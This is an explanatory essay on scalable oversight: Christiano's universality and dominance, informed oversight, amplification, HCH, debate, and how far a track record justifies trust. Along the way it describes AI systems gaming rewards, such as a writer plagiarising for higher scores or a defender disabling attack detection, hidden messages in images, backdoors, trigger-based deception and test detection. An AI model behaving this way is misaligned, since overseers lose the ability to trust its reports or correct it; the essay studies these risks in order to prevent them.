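# Whether an overseer must understand the heuristics of an AI system it trusts

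## The question and the ideas it rests on

An overseer is a person, team or AI system that judges another AI system's output, deciding which answers to accept, which actions to reward during training, and when to stop the system. This is difficult because the rules of a modern AI system come from a training process rather than a programmer. Training searches an enormous space of possible rules and keeps those that give good results, and even the people who ran it may be unable to say why those rules work. A rule kept because of its results is called a heuristic. It is opaque if people can inspect its inputs, its outputs and perhaps its code and still cannot explain why it works. Whether an overseer can be reliable without understanding such heuristics is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want.

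Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the question its present form in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). In his example, a computation starts with a set of correctly labeled images and searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well. It then runs that program on a new image and outputs a label, such as "dog". Nobody designed the program. Suppose also that nobody can explain why it works. Most people would still bet on the label, because the program has a track record of past cases in which somebody compared its answers with the right ones.

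Christiano used the example of a search over programs to answer a doubt about his own project, which is that overseers seem not to need to understand heuristics. An overseer that does not understand a heuristic seems to have no reason to expect good answers from it, and one that does trust the heuristic can just use it. In the example, the program's track record gives the overseer a reason to expect accurate labels even though nobody understands how the program works. But an overseer that just uses the program gets only the label and misses whatever else the program detected about the image.

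### Three things an overseer might understand

An overseer might understand how the program runs. If the program is short, an engineer can follow every multiplication. An overseer might also understand why the program works, which takes an argument that steps like these should tend to produce correct labels. And it might understand what the program's working implies about dogs, or about the particular photograph it is labelling. Christiano's example is a classifier that in effect "believes" a certain curve runs through the new image, a curve typical of pictures labelled "dog". He uses "believes" loosely, for what an observer could reasonably infer from the program's behaviour. A more sophisticated program might deduce a good deal about the scene from premises that held up on the training images. But training tested only the labels, so any implied claims about a curve, or about where the dog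 is standing, remain unchecked.

A person can easily have one kind of understanding without the others. An engineer can follow every step of a model's arithmetic without knowing why it picks out dogs. A shepherd may know what a red evening sky implies about tomorrow's weather and rely on it, but have no theory of why it works.

Christiano thinks a reliable overseer must understand everything a well-supported heuristic implies about its subject, but need not know why the heuristic works. Finding that explanation is a separate problem from finding the heuristic, and may be much harder. Both parts of his answer are open to dispute. Requiring the overseer to understand all the implications seems excessive when the system only has to label a photograph, and the reason he requires it becomes clear only in light of the training methods he was trying to make safe.

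### Amplification, HCH and debate

Training a system on a task requires a way to tell good performance from bad. In Go, the rules determine who won, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither automatic scoring nor a person's judgment works, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system. One person cannot judge the designs well, and evidence of how they turn out takes ten years to arrive.

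Their method, iterated amplification, gives the human judge several copies of the system as assistants during training. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, then collects the copies' answers and combines them. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. At the start the copies answer at random and the person does all the work. Once the system has learned the simplest answers, the person can rely on it for slightly harder questions, it learns to answer those, and the process repeats. At every stage the person with the copies should be "modestly smarter" than one copy alone, so the standard the system learns to match rises as the system improves.

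The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one of them, the system sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after many shuffles. The program only splits the question into smaller ones. To find the effect of 2*k* shuffles, it asks where *k* shuffles take the item, then where *k* more take it from there. The system learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a system that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This is decent evidence that the loop is stable but, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, not that people can split up real problems.

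Their passing remark that the finished system may "learn heuristics that treat the problem holistically" matters more to the present question than their results. Training discards the splitting, so the system may reach its answers in a quite different way from the person. They counted this as a strength, because treating a problem as a whole is often far more efficient than splitting it up. But it also means that a method built on steps a person can follow produces a system that need not follow those steps, and the overseer faces the same problem as with the image classifier.

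In the experiments, the system only imitated the combined answer. Christiano and colleagues suspected, however, that many important applications would turn the overseer's judgement into a reward and train the system to maximise it. A system trained this way gains from anything the overseer misjudges, so the overseer has to stay ahead of the system as it becomes more capable.

In 2016, Christiano described an idealised version of a person with assistants, called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a question and a machine that answers any further question exactly as that same person would if they had the machine too. This gives a tree of copies of one person, each able to hand parts of the problem down. Someone who cannot prove a theorem may see that a few lemmas would settle it and send each lemma to a copy, which returns a proof or admits defeat, possibly after consulting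 copies of its own. Each person has to make the question smaller, because if everyone handed it down unchanged, the tree would grow forever without answering it. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) treats HCH as the limit on what amplification with a human overseer could accomplish. This limit creates a danger because ordinary training may find a way of reasoning that works but that no tree of people can make sense of, and the resulting system will then have an advantage that its overseer cannot match.

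Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), relies on a second AI system to keep up with the first. The two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example by favouring whichever side said the most useful true thing. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth convincingly and look for what the other left out. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The judge may be much weaker than the debaters, but judge and debaters together must still keep up with whatever either debater knows, because a consideration that neither side can explain in terms the judge can follow won't affect the verdict.

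Saunders drew attention to a version of amplification in which the problem is especially stark because each person in the tree sees very little at a time. Inputs are kept small for security, since a rich enough input might contain a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts whoever reads it, and the corruption could then spread from copy to copy. Christiano had guessed that a person who only ever meets about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one who meets 10³⁰ probably would not. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts these figures to roughly 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image, and six pixels are too few for anyone to recognise a dog. Human eyesight is a heuristic that works on whole pictures and that people cannot explain, so an overseer shown only a few pixels could not use it. Saunders credits Wei Dai, a computer scientist who questioned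 Christiano's proposals closely, with the point that such an overseer would no longer reason like a human at all.

Christiano responded with a game inspired by Irving's work on debate. He had played three rounds of it. Two debaters argue about the contents of an image that the judge cannot see. One claims that it shows a cat, because it has pointy ears. When the other debater challenges this, the first says that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get narrower until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

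Three rounds of a parlour game are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a judge can reach a sound belief about a picture without using any visual skill or having a theory of how vision works. The judge does need someone who can explain what the visual heuristic implies, in steps that end in something checkable. A human debater can do this for cats, at least roughly. The program found by the search over programs has nobody to explain its heuristics, and if it relies on a pattern that nobody has a word for, it is unclear who could.

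Researchers now group these methods under scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that exceed the judge's own abilities. The problem that prompted them remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) attributes it to the speed and complexity of modern machine learning, which rule out exhaustive inspection. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists a series of later protocols that descend from debate. Outside training, the usual arrangement is simpler. The overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

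### The informed oversight problem

Amplification and debate both try to make the overseer smarter than the system it trains. Christiano argued in 2016 that this is not enough, and he returned to the argument in 2019. He called the difficulty the informed oversight problem.

Suppose a system is being trained to write original fiction, and an overseer that reads and writes better than the system scores each piece. The system submits a passage copied from an existing book. The overseer has not searched that book, and it cannot search every book each time a story comes in. Suppose an honest effort deserves 6 out of 10 and a plagiarised passage deserves 0. The overseer doesn't recognise the plagiarism and gives the passage 9 for its fine prose, so training pushes the system towards plagiarism. The overseer's better taste doesn't prevent this, because the overseer lacks a fact that the system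 has, which is that the passage was copied. If anything, its taste makes the problem worse, since it is quick to recognise good writing.

In the other example, the system defends a computer against attackers. The overseer sees every bit that crosses every interface, but a string of bits can look innocuous and do great damage later, and the overseer can learn almost nothing about what it will do just by seeing it. Suppose the overseer gives a high reward whenever it looks as if no attack took place. The system then searches for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude that all is well, and one such action is to disable whatever would have revealed an attack. The system could know more than a smarter overseer about what the bits will do. In Christiano's account, training adjusts the system's parameters over a great mass of data, in whatever direction improves its actions, and an ability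 to reason about the world comes out of this. The overseer can study the same data, but nothing guarantees that its explicit methods will recover everything the system learned in training.

jessicat, in *Informed oversight* (2016), an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, stated the problem more formally. Write *U*(*y*) for the true value of an action *y* and *R*(*y*) for the reward that the overseer gives it. The system picks the action with the highest *R*. This is harmless if *R*(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) from the system's standpoint, meaning that the system cannot foresee any error in it: maximising the reward and maximising the value it expects then come to the same thing. In the plagiarism case the system can foresee the error. It has *R* = 9 for the copied passage and *R* = 6 for the honest one, while the values it could work out for itself are 0 and 6. The ranking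 flips, and it flips on one piece of private knowledge, however many other things the overseer knows better.

The entry's own examples are starker because the overseer's difficulty cannot be blamed on laziness. In one, a system solves a sudoku that has many solutions and gives the overseer part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will not match that part, so it cannot tell whether the part can be completed. In another, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret messages in the pixels. If it cannot detect such messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score, so the system has no reason to leave the messages out.

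These two cases call for different remedies, as a comment beneath Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows. The sudoku solver can justify itself by showing the rest of its solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. For the cat picture, there can be a short proof of guilt but not of innocence, and a guilty system would have to supply that proof against itself. The same is true of plagiarism, which can be proved with one book but not ruled out with one.

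An overseer could refuse to reward anything it cannot understand. Christiano objects that a system under this rule would fall behind a rival without it, because a great deal of effective action seems to rest on regularities that hold up in practice but are hard to explain. Actions also can't be divided cleanly into those an overseer understands and those it doesn't, since nearly any action has some consequences of each kind.

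The alternative is to let the overseer look inside the system and use whatever information the system used. jessicat noted that the overseer must then understand something about how the system's thinking works. The image classifier shows why this is difficult, since nobody can explain its success even though anyone may read its code. The overseer needs to learn every relevant thing the system knows. This is less than a full account of the machinery, but in one respect it is more demanding than being generally superior to the system. Christiano calls an overseer "ascription universal" if it can do this for any computation up to a given size, and he defined the term through a relation between two sets of beliefs that he called dominance.

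## What it means for an overseer to know what a computation knows

Comparing what an overseer knows with what a computation knows requires a way to define what each believes. In *Towards formalizing universality*, an observer chooses a language, such as English with compound terms of any length, asks the overseer questions in it, and treats the answers as the overseer's beliefs. Asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), the overseer might answer "probably, though it's hard to be sure", and that answer would count as its belief. This method would miss the beliefs of somebody who speaks only Spanish, or who lies. Christiano accepts this limitation because an alignment method can use only the beliefs that an overseer will state on request.

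It is harder to tell what an image classifier has detected in a photograph, because it outputs only labels. An observer has to infer its beliefs from how it behaves or how it works.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano allows many ways of attributing beliefs to a computation. If a program answers questions in some encoding, the observer can accept the answers at face value, or work out what hidden facts the program would have to believe to give them. With a chess program, the observer can set up a board, see which move the program makes, assume that it is trying to win, and infer the beliefs that would make the move sensible. One might be that black wins a certain line of play, and another might be a general rule such as "a pawn is worth 3 tempi", where a tempo is a gain of one turn.

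The observer can also look at how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the input 113327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, the observer might conclude that the program "knows" 113327 is prime. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make this idea precise, because 113327 is necessarily prime and it is unclear what it would mean for it to be composite.

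The observer can also legitimately ascribe beliefs to part of a system, or to a system under certain conditions. A system that answers differently in English and in Spanish can have two sets of beliefs. If part of a program arranges data in memory for fast access, the observer can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

These procedures only define a standard, and nobody is supposed to carry them out on a real system. Different procedures would ascribe different beliefs even to the same person, and Christiano declines to say which beliefs the person "really" holds. He instead requires the overseer to do at least as well as all of them. For example, the chess program's moves imply beliefs about chess if it is trying to win and beliefs about what people play if it is trying to pass for a human player, and its overseer has to match both sets of beliefs.

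There has to be a limit on how generously we interpret a computation's output. Suppose a program prints 1 whatever number it receives. An interpreter could read the 1 as "prime" when the number is prime and as "not prime" otherwise, and so credit the program with perfect knowledge of the primes. But the interpreter has to test every number to apply this reading, so the knowledge comes from the interpreter. Christiano rules out such cases by requiring that the ascription not do the "hard work" itself. He has no exact test for this and relies on examples of reasonable procedures. He calls the question of what counts as reasonable the biggest source of informality in his definition.

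Ascribing merely silly beliefs to a computation does no harm. When a commenter asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that one could just as well ascribe to it beliefs about which operations please God. An overseer can easily do better than arbitrary beliefs like these, and a computation is hard to match only when it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

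### Dominance

No overseer could make the more accurate estimate of every quantity, so "at least as well" should not be defined to require this. Suppose an overseer knows everything the computation knows, plus the fact that the animal in a photograph has pointed ears. That fact makes a cat more likely, so if the animal is a German shepherd, the overseer's estimate is less accurate than the computation's.

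Christiano therefore brings in an observer and asks whose estimates the observer would follow. He represents beliefs as expectations, which amount to an endless table with one estimate for every quantity. Write 𝔼 for the observer's table, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's, and 𝔼² for the one ascribed to the computation. From the observer's standpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

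for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X is the quantity being estimated, and "bounded" means that it stays between two fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its expectation is the probability of yes. Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is information about the two tables, for instance that the overseer puts the probability of a dog near 0.9 while the computation puts it near 0.05. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning this information, and the right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. If the two sides are equal whatever the information is, the observer defers to the overseer even after learning what the computation believes, so the computation's beliefs add nothing to the overseer's.

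Christiano calls Φ "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and topologically open. When an open property holds, somebody can confirm it by reading finitely many entries in the tables to finitely many decimal places. For example, "the overseer's estimate lies between 0.89 and 0.91" is open, but "the overseer's estimate is exactly 0.9" is not, because no finite number of decimal places would confirm it.

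Conditions of this kind matter most when X concerns the overseer's own estimates. Suppose X is 1 if the overseer gives "X is 1" a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. Whatever probability the overseer gives, an observer who hears it can work out X and give a better estimate. Christiano thought the definition would need at least continuity to avoid paradoxes like this. A quantity that changes smoothly with the overseer's estimate can have a consistent answer. For example, if X is one minus the overseer's estimate of X, the overseer can answer one half and be right.

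### Why the overseer cannot ignore a heuristic that works

Suppose the program found by the search in Christiano's image example is run on a new photograph. The overseer puts the probability that the photograph shows a dog at 0.9, and the program puts it at 0.05. The observer knows that in past disagreements of this kind the program was right 19 times in 20.

Let X be 1 if the photograph shows a dog, and let the news Φ be the two estimates. After hearing both, the observer sides with the program and expects a dog in only one such case out of 20, so the left side of the equation is 0.05. The right side is the overseer's estimate, 0.9. Dominance therefore fails, because the equation has to hold for every quantity and all nice properties. It fails even if the overseer knows far more about dogs than the program does.

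If the program had no track record and gave no explanation, an observer who heard its estimate of 0.05 would have little reason to move away from 0.9, and dominance could survive even if the program happened to be excellent. So the overseer has to compete only with beliefs that the observer has some reason to trust, which excludes lucky guesses. If one program prints "there are infinitely many twin primes" and another prints the opposite, one of them must be right, but the observer has no reason to follow either. Christiano makes dominance depend on how a computation arrives at its estimates as well as on the estimates. If one program does a lot of work to reach a number and another has the same number written into its code, the observer may trust only the first.

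The overseer can repair the failure in the dog case by adopting the program's 0.05. But dominance covers every quantity, and an observer might ascribe beliefs to the program about more than its label. Let Y be 1 if a certain curve runs through the photograph. Suppose a reasonable ascription gives the program a probability of 0.95 that Y is 1, while the overseer, having copied only the label, assigns 0.5. If the observer thinks the program gets its labels right because it detects such curves, the observer will also assign 0.95, and dominance fails again.

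This is why Christiano demands that an overseer understand everything such a heuristic implies. The weak point is the step from the label to the curve, and he himself expects the program's beliefs to be accurate only "in some respects". How far a record of correct labels supports a belief about curves is partly a statistical question.

### Overseers matched to the computation

No single overseer could dominate every computation, since there are always computations with more sophisticated beliefs. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore defines a family of overseers, A[C], one for each computation C. An overseer epistemically dominates C if the beliefs it states dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. Both properties are relative to an observer and to the language in which people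 question the overseer.

In the idealised form, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, so equally complex computations have the same overseer. Christiano's example is a debate of *n* rounds, which he hoped would dominate any fast computation with *n* − 1 rounds of alternation. A computation alternates when it switches between checking whether some move exists and checking whether that move works against every reply, as when working out whether a chess position is won.

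Another idealised design uses HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, both to choose advice and to answer questions with it. Given a question, HCH scores every possible piece of advice about as long as the description of C by how informative it would be. HCH then answers the question using the highest-scoring advice. The advice could be C itself, since C's code is about the right length. The design is idealised because no real machine could search all strings of that length.

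In the practical form, the overseer can use the computation C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate whose debaters share the network's weights and activations throughout training. Weights are the numbers training adjusts, and activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs. The debaters could also point to individual training examples.

In both forms, Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compared this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. In the comments, he gave one version of the target, in which an HCH with advice and a budget of *kn* dominates an HCH with no advice and a budget of *n*, for some constant *k*.

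He did not claim to have such an overseer. He doubted that any of the idealised designs would work if the people in them could read inputs of any kind, and he thought the practical ones needed further mechanisms. He also did not expect a practical version to be universal unless the idealised version was. Even if the idealised version was universal, the practical one could fail, because sharing weights or inspecting the network might be too weak a substitute for perfect optimisation.

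### How dominance would solve informed oversight

If somebody did build such an overseer, it would remove the incentive to fool the overseer that makes informed oversight difficult. Let U(*a*) be the true value of an action *a*, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let the overseer reward each action with its own best estimate of that value:

r(*a*) = 𝔼¹[U(*a*)]

Assume that the system always chooses the action with the higher reward, and that nothing changes between training and use. Suppose it chooses *a*₁ over *a*₂. Write D for the difference in true value, U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂). The overseer gave *a*₁ the higher reward, so its estimate of D is above zero. D is bounded, and "the overseer's estimate of D is above zero" is a nice property, so dominance gives

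𝔼[D | 𝔼¹[D] > 0] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[D] | 𝔼¹[D] > 0] > 0

The observer therefore also expects *a*₁ to be the better action. Suppose the observer then learns that the system's own estimate of D is negative, which would usually be alarming. Under dominance, this doesn't change the observer's expectation, because the equation holds whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs.

The plagiarism case shows how the argument fails without dominance. The overseer scores the copied passage 9 and the honest one 6, so it estimates D at 9 − 6 = +3. The system knows about the copying, so it estimates D at 0 − 6 = −6. An observer who hears both estimates, and knows that the system can tell where the passage came from, will also estimate −6, so the left side of the equation is −6 and the right side is +3. An overseer that dominated the system would have learned about the copying and given the passage 0,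 and the honest passage would have won. The argument includes no method by which the overseer could discover the copying.

Dominance differs slightly from Arbital's condition for a safe reward, which is that the system itself cannot foresee any error in the reward. A system with a false theory of the world would "foresee" errors that aren't there, and so violate this condition. Under dominance, the observer makes the judgement, and can learn what the system believes and dismiss it as nonsense.

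The guarantee is therefore only as good as the observer's judgement. Christiano supposes that C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor will work, A[C] will know about it. He grants that C could still get lucky if it relies on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true. But the observer has no reason to expect this. Christiano thinks that is good enough, because people worry about AI because of an argument that something bad will happen, and a method that refutes the argument addresses the worry, even though something bad may still happen.

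An overseer that relies on knowing what a system knows also relies heavily on the assumption that nothing changes between training and use. A system might behave well until somebody publishes the prime factors of a particular huge number, and badly from then on. It would earn full reward throughout training. If it also held no belief about its later behaviour, even an overseer that knew everything the system knew would get no warning.

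### An observer with private knowledge

Dominance requires the observer to trust the overseer outright, not just more than the computation. If the observer learns that the overseer's estimate is about *x*, the equation requires the observer's estimate to be about *x* too, whatever it was before. The overseer must therefore know everything the observer knows. Christiano says that a debate he judges himself may be universal from his perspective, but one judged by Alice can be only if he believes that she knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well while a user with different beliefs disagrees, which he says is normal for any product.

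A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out how easily the requirement fails. Suppose the observer has just thought of a random number. No overseer can know it, so the equation fails for that number, and no overseer dominates anything. The commenter suggested a different condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In words, once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about the overseer or the computation doesn't change the observer's own estimate. The random number is no longer a problem, because the observer already knows it.

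Christiano agreed that it would be good to relax the requirement, but gave a counterexample to the new condition. In a concrete version, one of two sealed envelopes holds £10 and the other is empty. The overseer and the computation both know which is which, but the observer does not. The observer has secretly picked envelope B, and X is the amount inside it. The overseer doesn't know which envelope the observer picked, so it estimates X at £5, and an observer who hears this also expects £5. The observer then hears that the computation estimates the contents of B at £10, and now expects £10. The computation's estimate changed the observer's expectation even though the overseer knew everything that the computation knew.

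Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in work on deference to experts. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from *Belief and the Will* (1984), a person defers to her future self: if she supposes that she will later give a claim probability *r*, she should give it probability *r* now. Dominance includes a principle of this form, with the overseer in place of the future self. Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are only better at weighing it. A person deferring to the second kind should ask what the expert would think given the person's own evidence. This would solve the envelope case, because the observer would tell the overseer about envelope B and the overseer would answer £10.

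It would not help with knowledge that the observer cannot put into words, such as the ability to recognise a dog. The overseer whose members each see only a few pixels therefore cannot be universal from the standpoint of anyone with normal eyesight. Christiano considered judging such an overseer from an "impoverished" standpoint that lacks the same abilities. A commenter asked why anybody should trust a standpoint less capable than their own. Christiano replied with the example of a person who is convinced that, if they knew little chemistry, they would expect an AI system to turn out well. The system might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but he thought the person should be "pretty happy" overall. He also blamed the problem on a deficient definition. He hoped that a better one would work directly with justified belief and need no observer, but he did not know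 how to find one, since philosophers had worked on similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and colleagues, argues that Reflection is also too strict because it fails when an expert is unsure whether her own opinions deserve deference. Dominance has a similar problem. If the observer hears that the overseer's probability for a dog is near 0.9, the observer is certain of that fact, so the equation requires the overseer to be certain of it too. Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker principle, total trust, which uses an inequality instead. It says that, given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. They show that this is equivalent to preferring, in every decision, to act on the expert's opinions rather than your own.

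An inequality of this kind would be enough for the reward argument, which only needs the observer to expect D to be at least zero whenever the overseer does. But the inequality would have to hold whatever the observer learned about the system's beliefs, and total trust does not guarantee that. In the dog example, someone could totally trust the overseer and still reverse their judgment after learning the program's 0.05.

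### Armstrong's objection and Hubinger's lookup table

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to inferring beliefs from behaviour at all. He had argued earlier that nobody can in general work out an agent's preferences from what it does, even with a rule that favours the simplest explanation, and he thought the same was true of beliefs. Suppose a chess program leaves its queen where the opponent can take it. The program may want to win and have missed the threat, or it may want to lose and have seen it. An observer can choose between these explanations only by assuming something about how rational the program is or what it wants. In Armstrong's view, the interpreter is then "prescribing" beliefs rather than ascribing them, and Christiano's Spanish speaker and dishonest answerer are two instances of a universal problem.

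Christiano told another commenter that he isn't assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. The overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the system, so nobody needs to choose between them. This works better for beliefs than it would for preferences, because acting on preferences wrongly ascribed to a person may do harm. Wrongly ascribed beliefs do little harm, since the overseer has no reason to trust them. But the answer depends heavily on which ways of ascribing beliefs count as reasonable. If they exclude the one that would have exposed a dangerous piece of knowledge, an overseer can meet the definition without having that knowledge.

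Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a case of this sort in 2019. He read universality as a form of honesty, in which a system's statements should give the observer as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. A system that secretly plans to deceive its programmers fails this test, because an observer who could read its hidden reasoning would learn something that its statements leave out. Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in his own arguments.

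An enormous lookup table could replace that system by listing, for every input, the output the system would have given. The table would take the same deceptive actions. But it does no reasoning, so an observer who looks for beliefs only in its internal reasoning will find nothing hidden and may pass it as safe. Hubinger worried that training might produce something similar, though he did not expect anyone to build an AI system as a literal table. Such a system would do no planning of its own but would carry out the results of planning that took place while it was being made. This could happen, for example, when a powerful system trains a simpler one.

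Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate but the process that produced it may not be, and the overseer needs to dominate that process. His prime number example shows why the two can differ. Suppose the table has a 1 next to 113327. The entry by itself is a fixed mark that would be there whether or not the number was prime. The calculation that filled it in would have written a 0 if the number had been composite, so only the table and the calculation together can be said to "know" that the number is prime.

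The original definition already allows for this. Christiano noted that anybody who selects from a large number of computations may find one that tricks the overseer, and that the remedy is to apply universality to the whole process, including the selection. In the image example, C likewise includes both the program and the search that found it. But this makes the overseer's task much larger. Hubinger pointed out that even if researchers learned to make every part of a finished AI system transparent, they might still be unable to guarantee universality unless they could also make its training transparent.

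## How a track record can justify trust in a procedure nobody understands

In Christiano's example, the observer trusted the image program because it had been right in 19 of the 20 past cases where its answer differed from the overseer's, though nobody could say why it was right. How much trust such a record deserves depends partly on arithmetic that surgeons also had to learn.

### What a clean record supports

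As keyhole surgery spread, surgeons began to report series of operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that Hanley had published in 1983. If none of *n* patients suffers a certain complication, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about 3/*n*.

The rule is easy to derive. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each case, and suppose that the cases are independent. One case goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of *n* cases would happen only one time in 20:

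(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is close even at *n* = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

If someone checks a program on 1,000 photographs and finds no errors, the record supports a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the record isn't long enough to establish that. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk was 4 in 1,000 for one series and 12 in 100 for another. They thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

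A clean record is also weaker evidence about future uses than it seems. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the next 1,000 uses would bring three failures on average. After 1,000 tests without a failure, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would see about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 uses all go well.

Under this rule, most track records are too short to rule out rare disasters. To support a failure rate below one in a million, an overseer needs about three million clean tests. At 1,000 tests a day that takes more than eight years, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The count restarts whenever the program changes, because the rule applies only to a fixed procedure. Even one in a million is not especially low for a system in heavy use, since at ten million actions a day it means ten failures daily. Some disasters also can't be tested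 for safely, because a failed test would itself be the disaster.

Some procedures deserve more trust than their record alone supports. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of an automated mathematician that searches for proofs and keeps the ones that pass a proof checker. Its programmer would trust it after modest testing, since the tests only have to catch mistakes in the code or the reasoning behind it. The programmer expects the theorems to be true mainly because of the checker, and can rely on it because they understand why the method works. An overseer has no such reason to trust an opaque heuristic.

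### Programs chosen because they fit the data

The 3/*n* rule applies to a procedure that somebody fixed before testing it. Training instead selects a program because it fits the data, so a perfect score on the training images is partly a result of that selection.

In an extreme case, the search looks through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long, and each of them labels photographs "dog" or "not dog" as if by tossing a coin. Each program has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of labeling 1,000 photographs correctly, so on average the search will find about one that does. On the next photograph, this program is as likely to be wrong as right.

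Learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, has a bound that allows for the search. Let *H* be the set of programs that the search could have returned, and |*H*| the number of programs in it. A program whose true error rate is above ε labels *n* images correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−ε*n*). The chance that any such program in *H* gets through is at most |*H*| times as large. Now let δ be the risk of being fooled that the overseer will accept. Setting |*H*|e^(−ε*n*) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

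ε = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program in *H* that fits all *n* images has an error rate of at most ε. The guarantee covers all of these programs at once, so the overseer doesn't need to know how the search chose one or how the chosen program works.

For programs of about 1,000 bits, ln|*H*| is about 693. A δ of 0.001 adds about 7. If the program fits 100,000 images, the bound on its error rate is 700/100,000, or 0.7%. With only 1,000 images, the bound is 70%, which is worse than tossing a coin and so provides no useful guarantee.

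Nearly all of the 700 comes from the size of the search, so searching more programs requires more data. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs and the chances for a bad one to fit by luck. This adds about 0.69 to the top of the fraction, so the overseer needs about 100 more images per bit to keep the bound at 0.7%.

Christiano made a similar point using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each claim and revises it as evidence arrives. He thinks a Bayesian can learn relatively easily that a program *f* "makes good predictions". But without an explanation, this claim starts with a low probability, which falls roughly in line with the complexity of *f*. Suppose a particular 1,000-bit program starts with odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to the rival claim that the labels are random. Each correct yes-or-no answer doubles its odds. After 1,000 correct answers the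 odds are even, and after ten more they are about 1,000 to one in the program's favour. An explanation of why the program works could raise its starting odds, so the overseer would need much less data.

An easier remedy is to test the finished program on images that the search never saw. The program is then fixed before the test, so the ln|*H*| term disappears. If it labels 100,000 fresh images without error, the bound at the same δ is about 0.007%, a hundred times tighter than before. If a developer instead tries 1,000 candidate programs on the same fresh set and keeps one that passes, the bound doubles to 0.014%, because the images were also used to choose the program.

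For large neural networks, fresh tests are almost the only option. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the formula would require more than a trillion examples to support an error rate of 1%. Networks of this size often do well on new data after training on far fewer examples, so simply counting settings greatly overestimates the number needed.

### What the bounds take for granted

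The bounds assume that new cases come independently from the same source as the old ones. Frames from the same video are not independent, so a hundred thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten tests than to a hundred thousand. The assumption also fails for a system that behaves well until somebody publishes the factors of a particular huge number, and for any system that behaves well because it detects when people are testing it. The arithmetic is still correct in these cases, but the bounds apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

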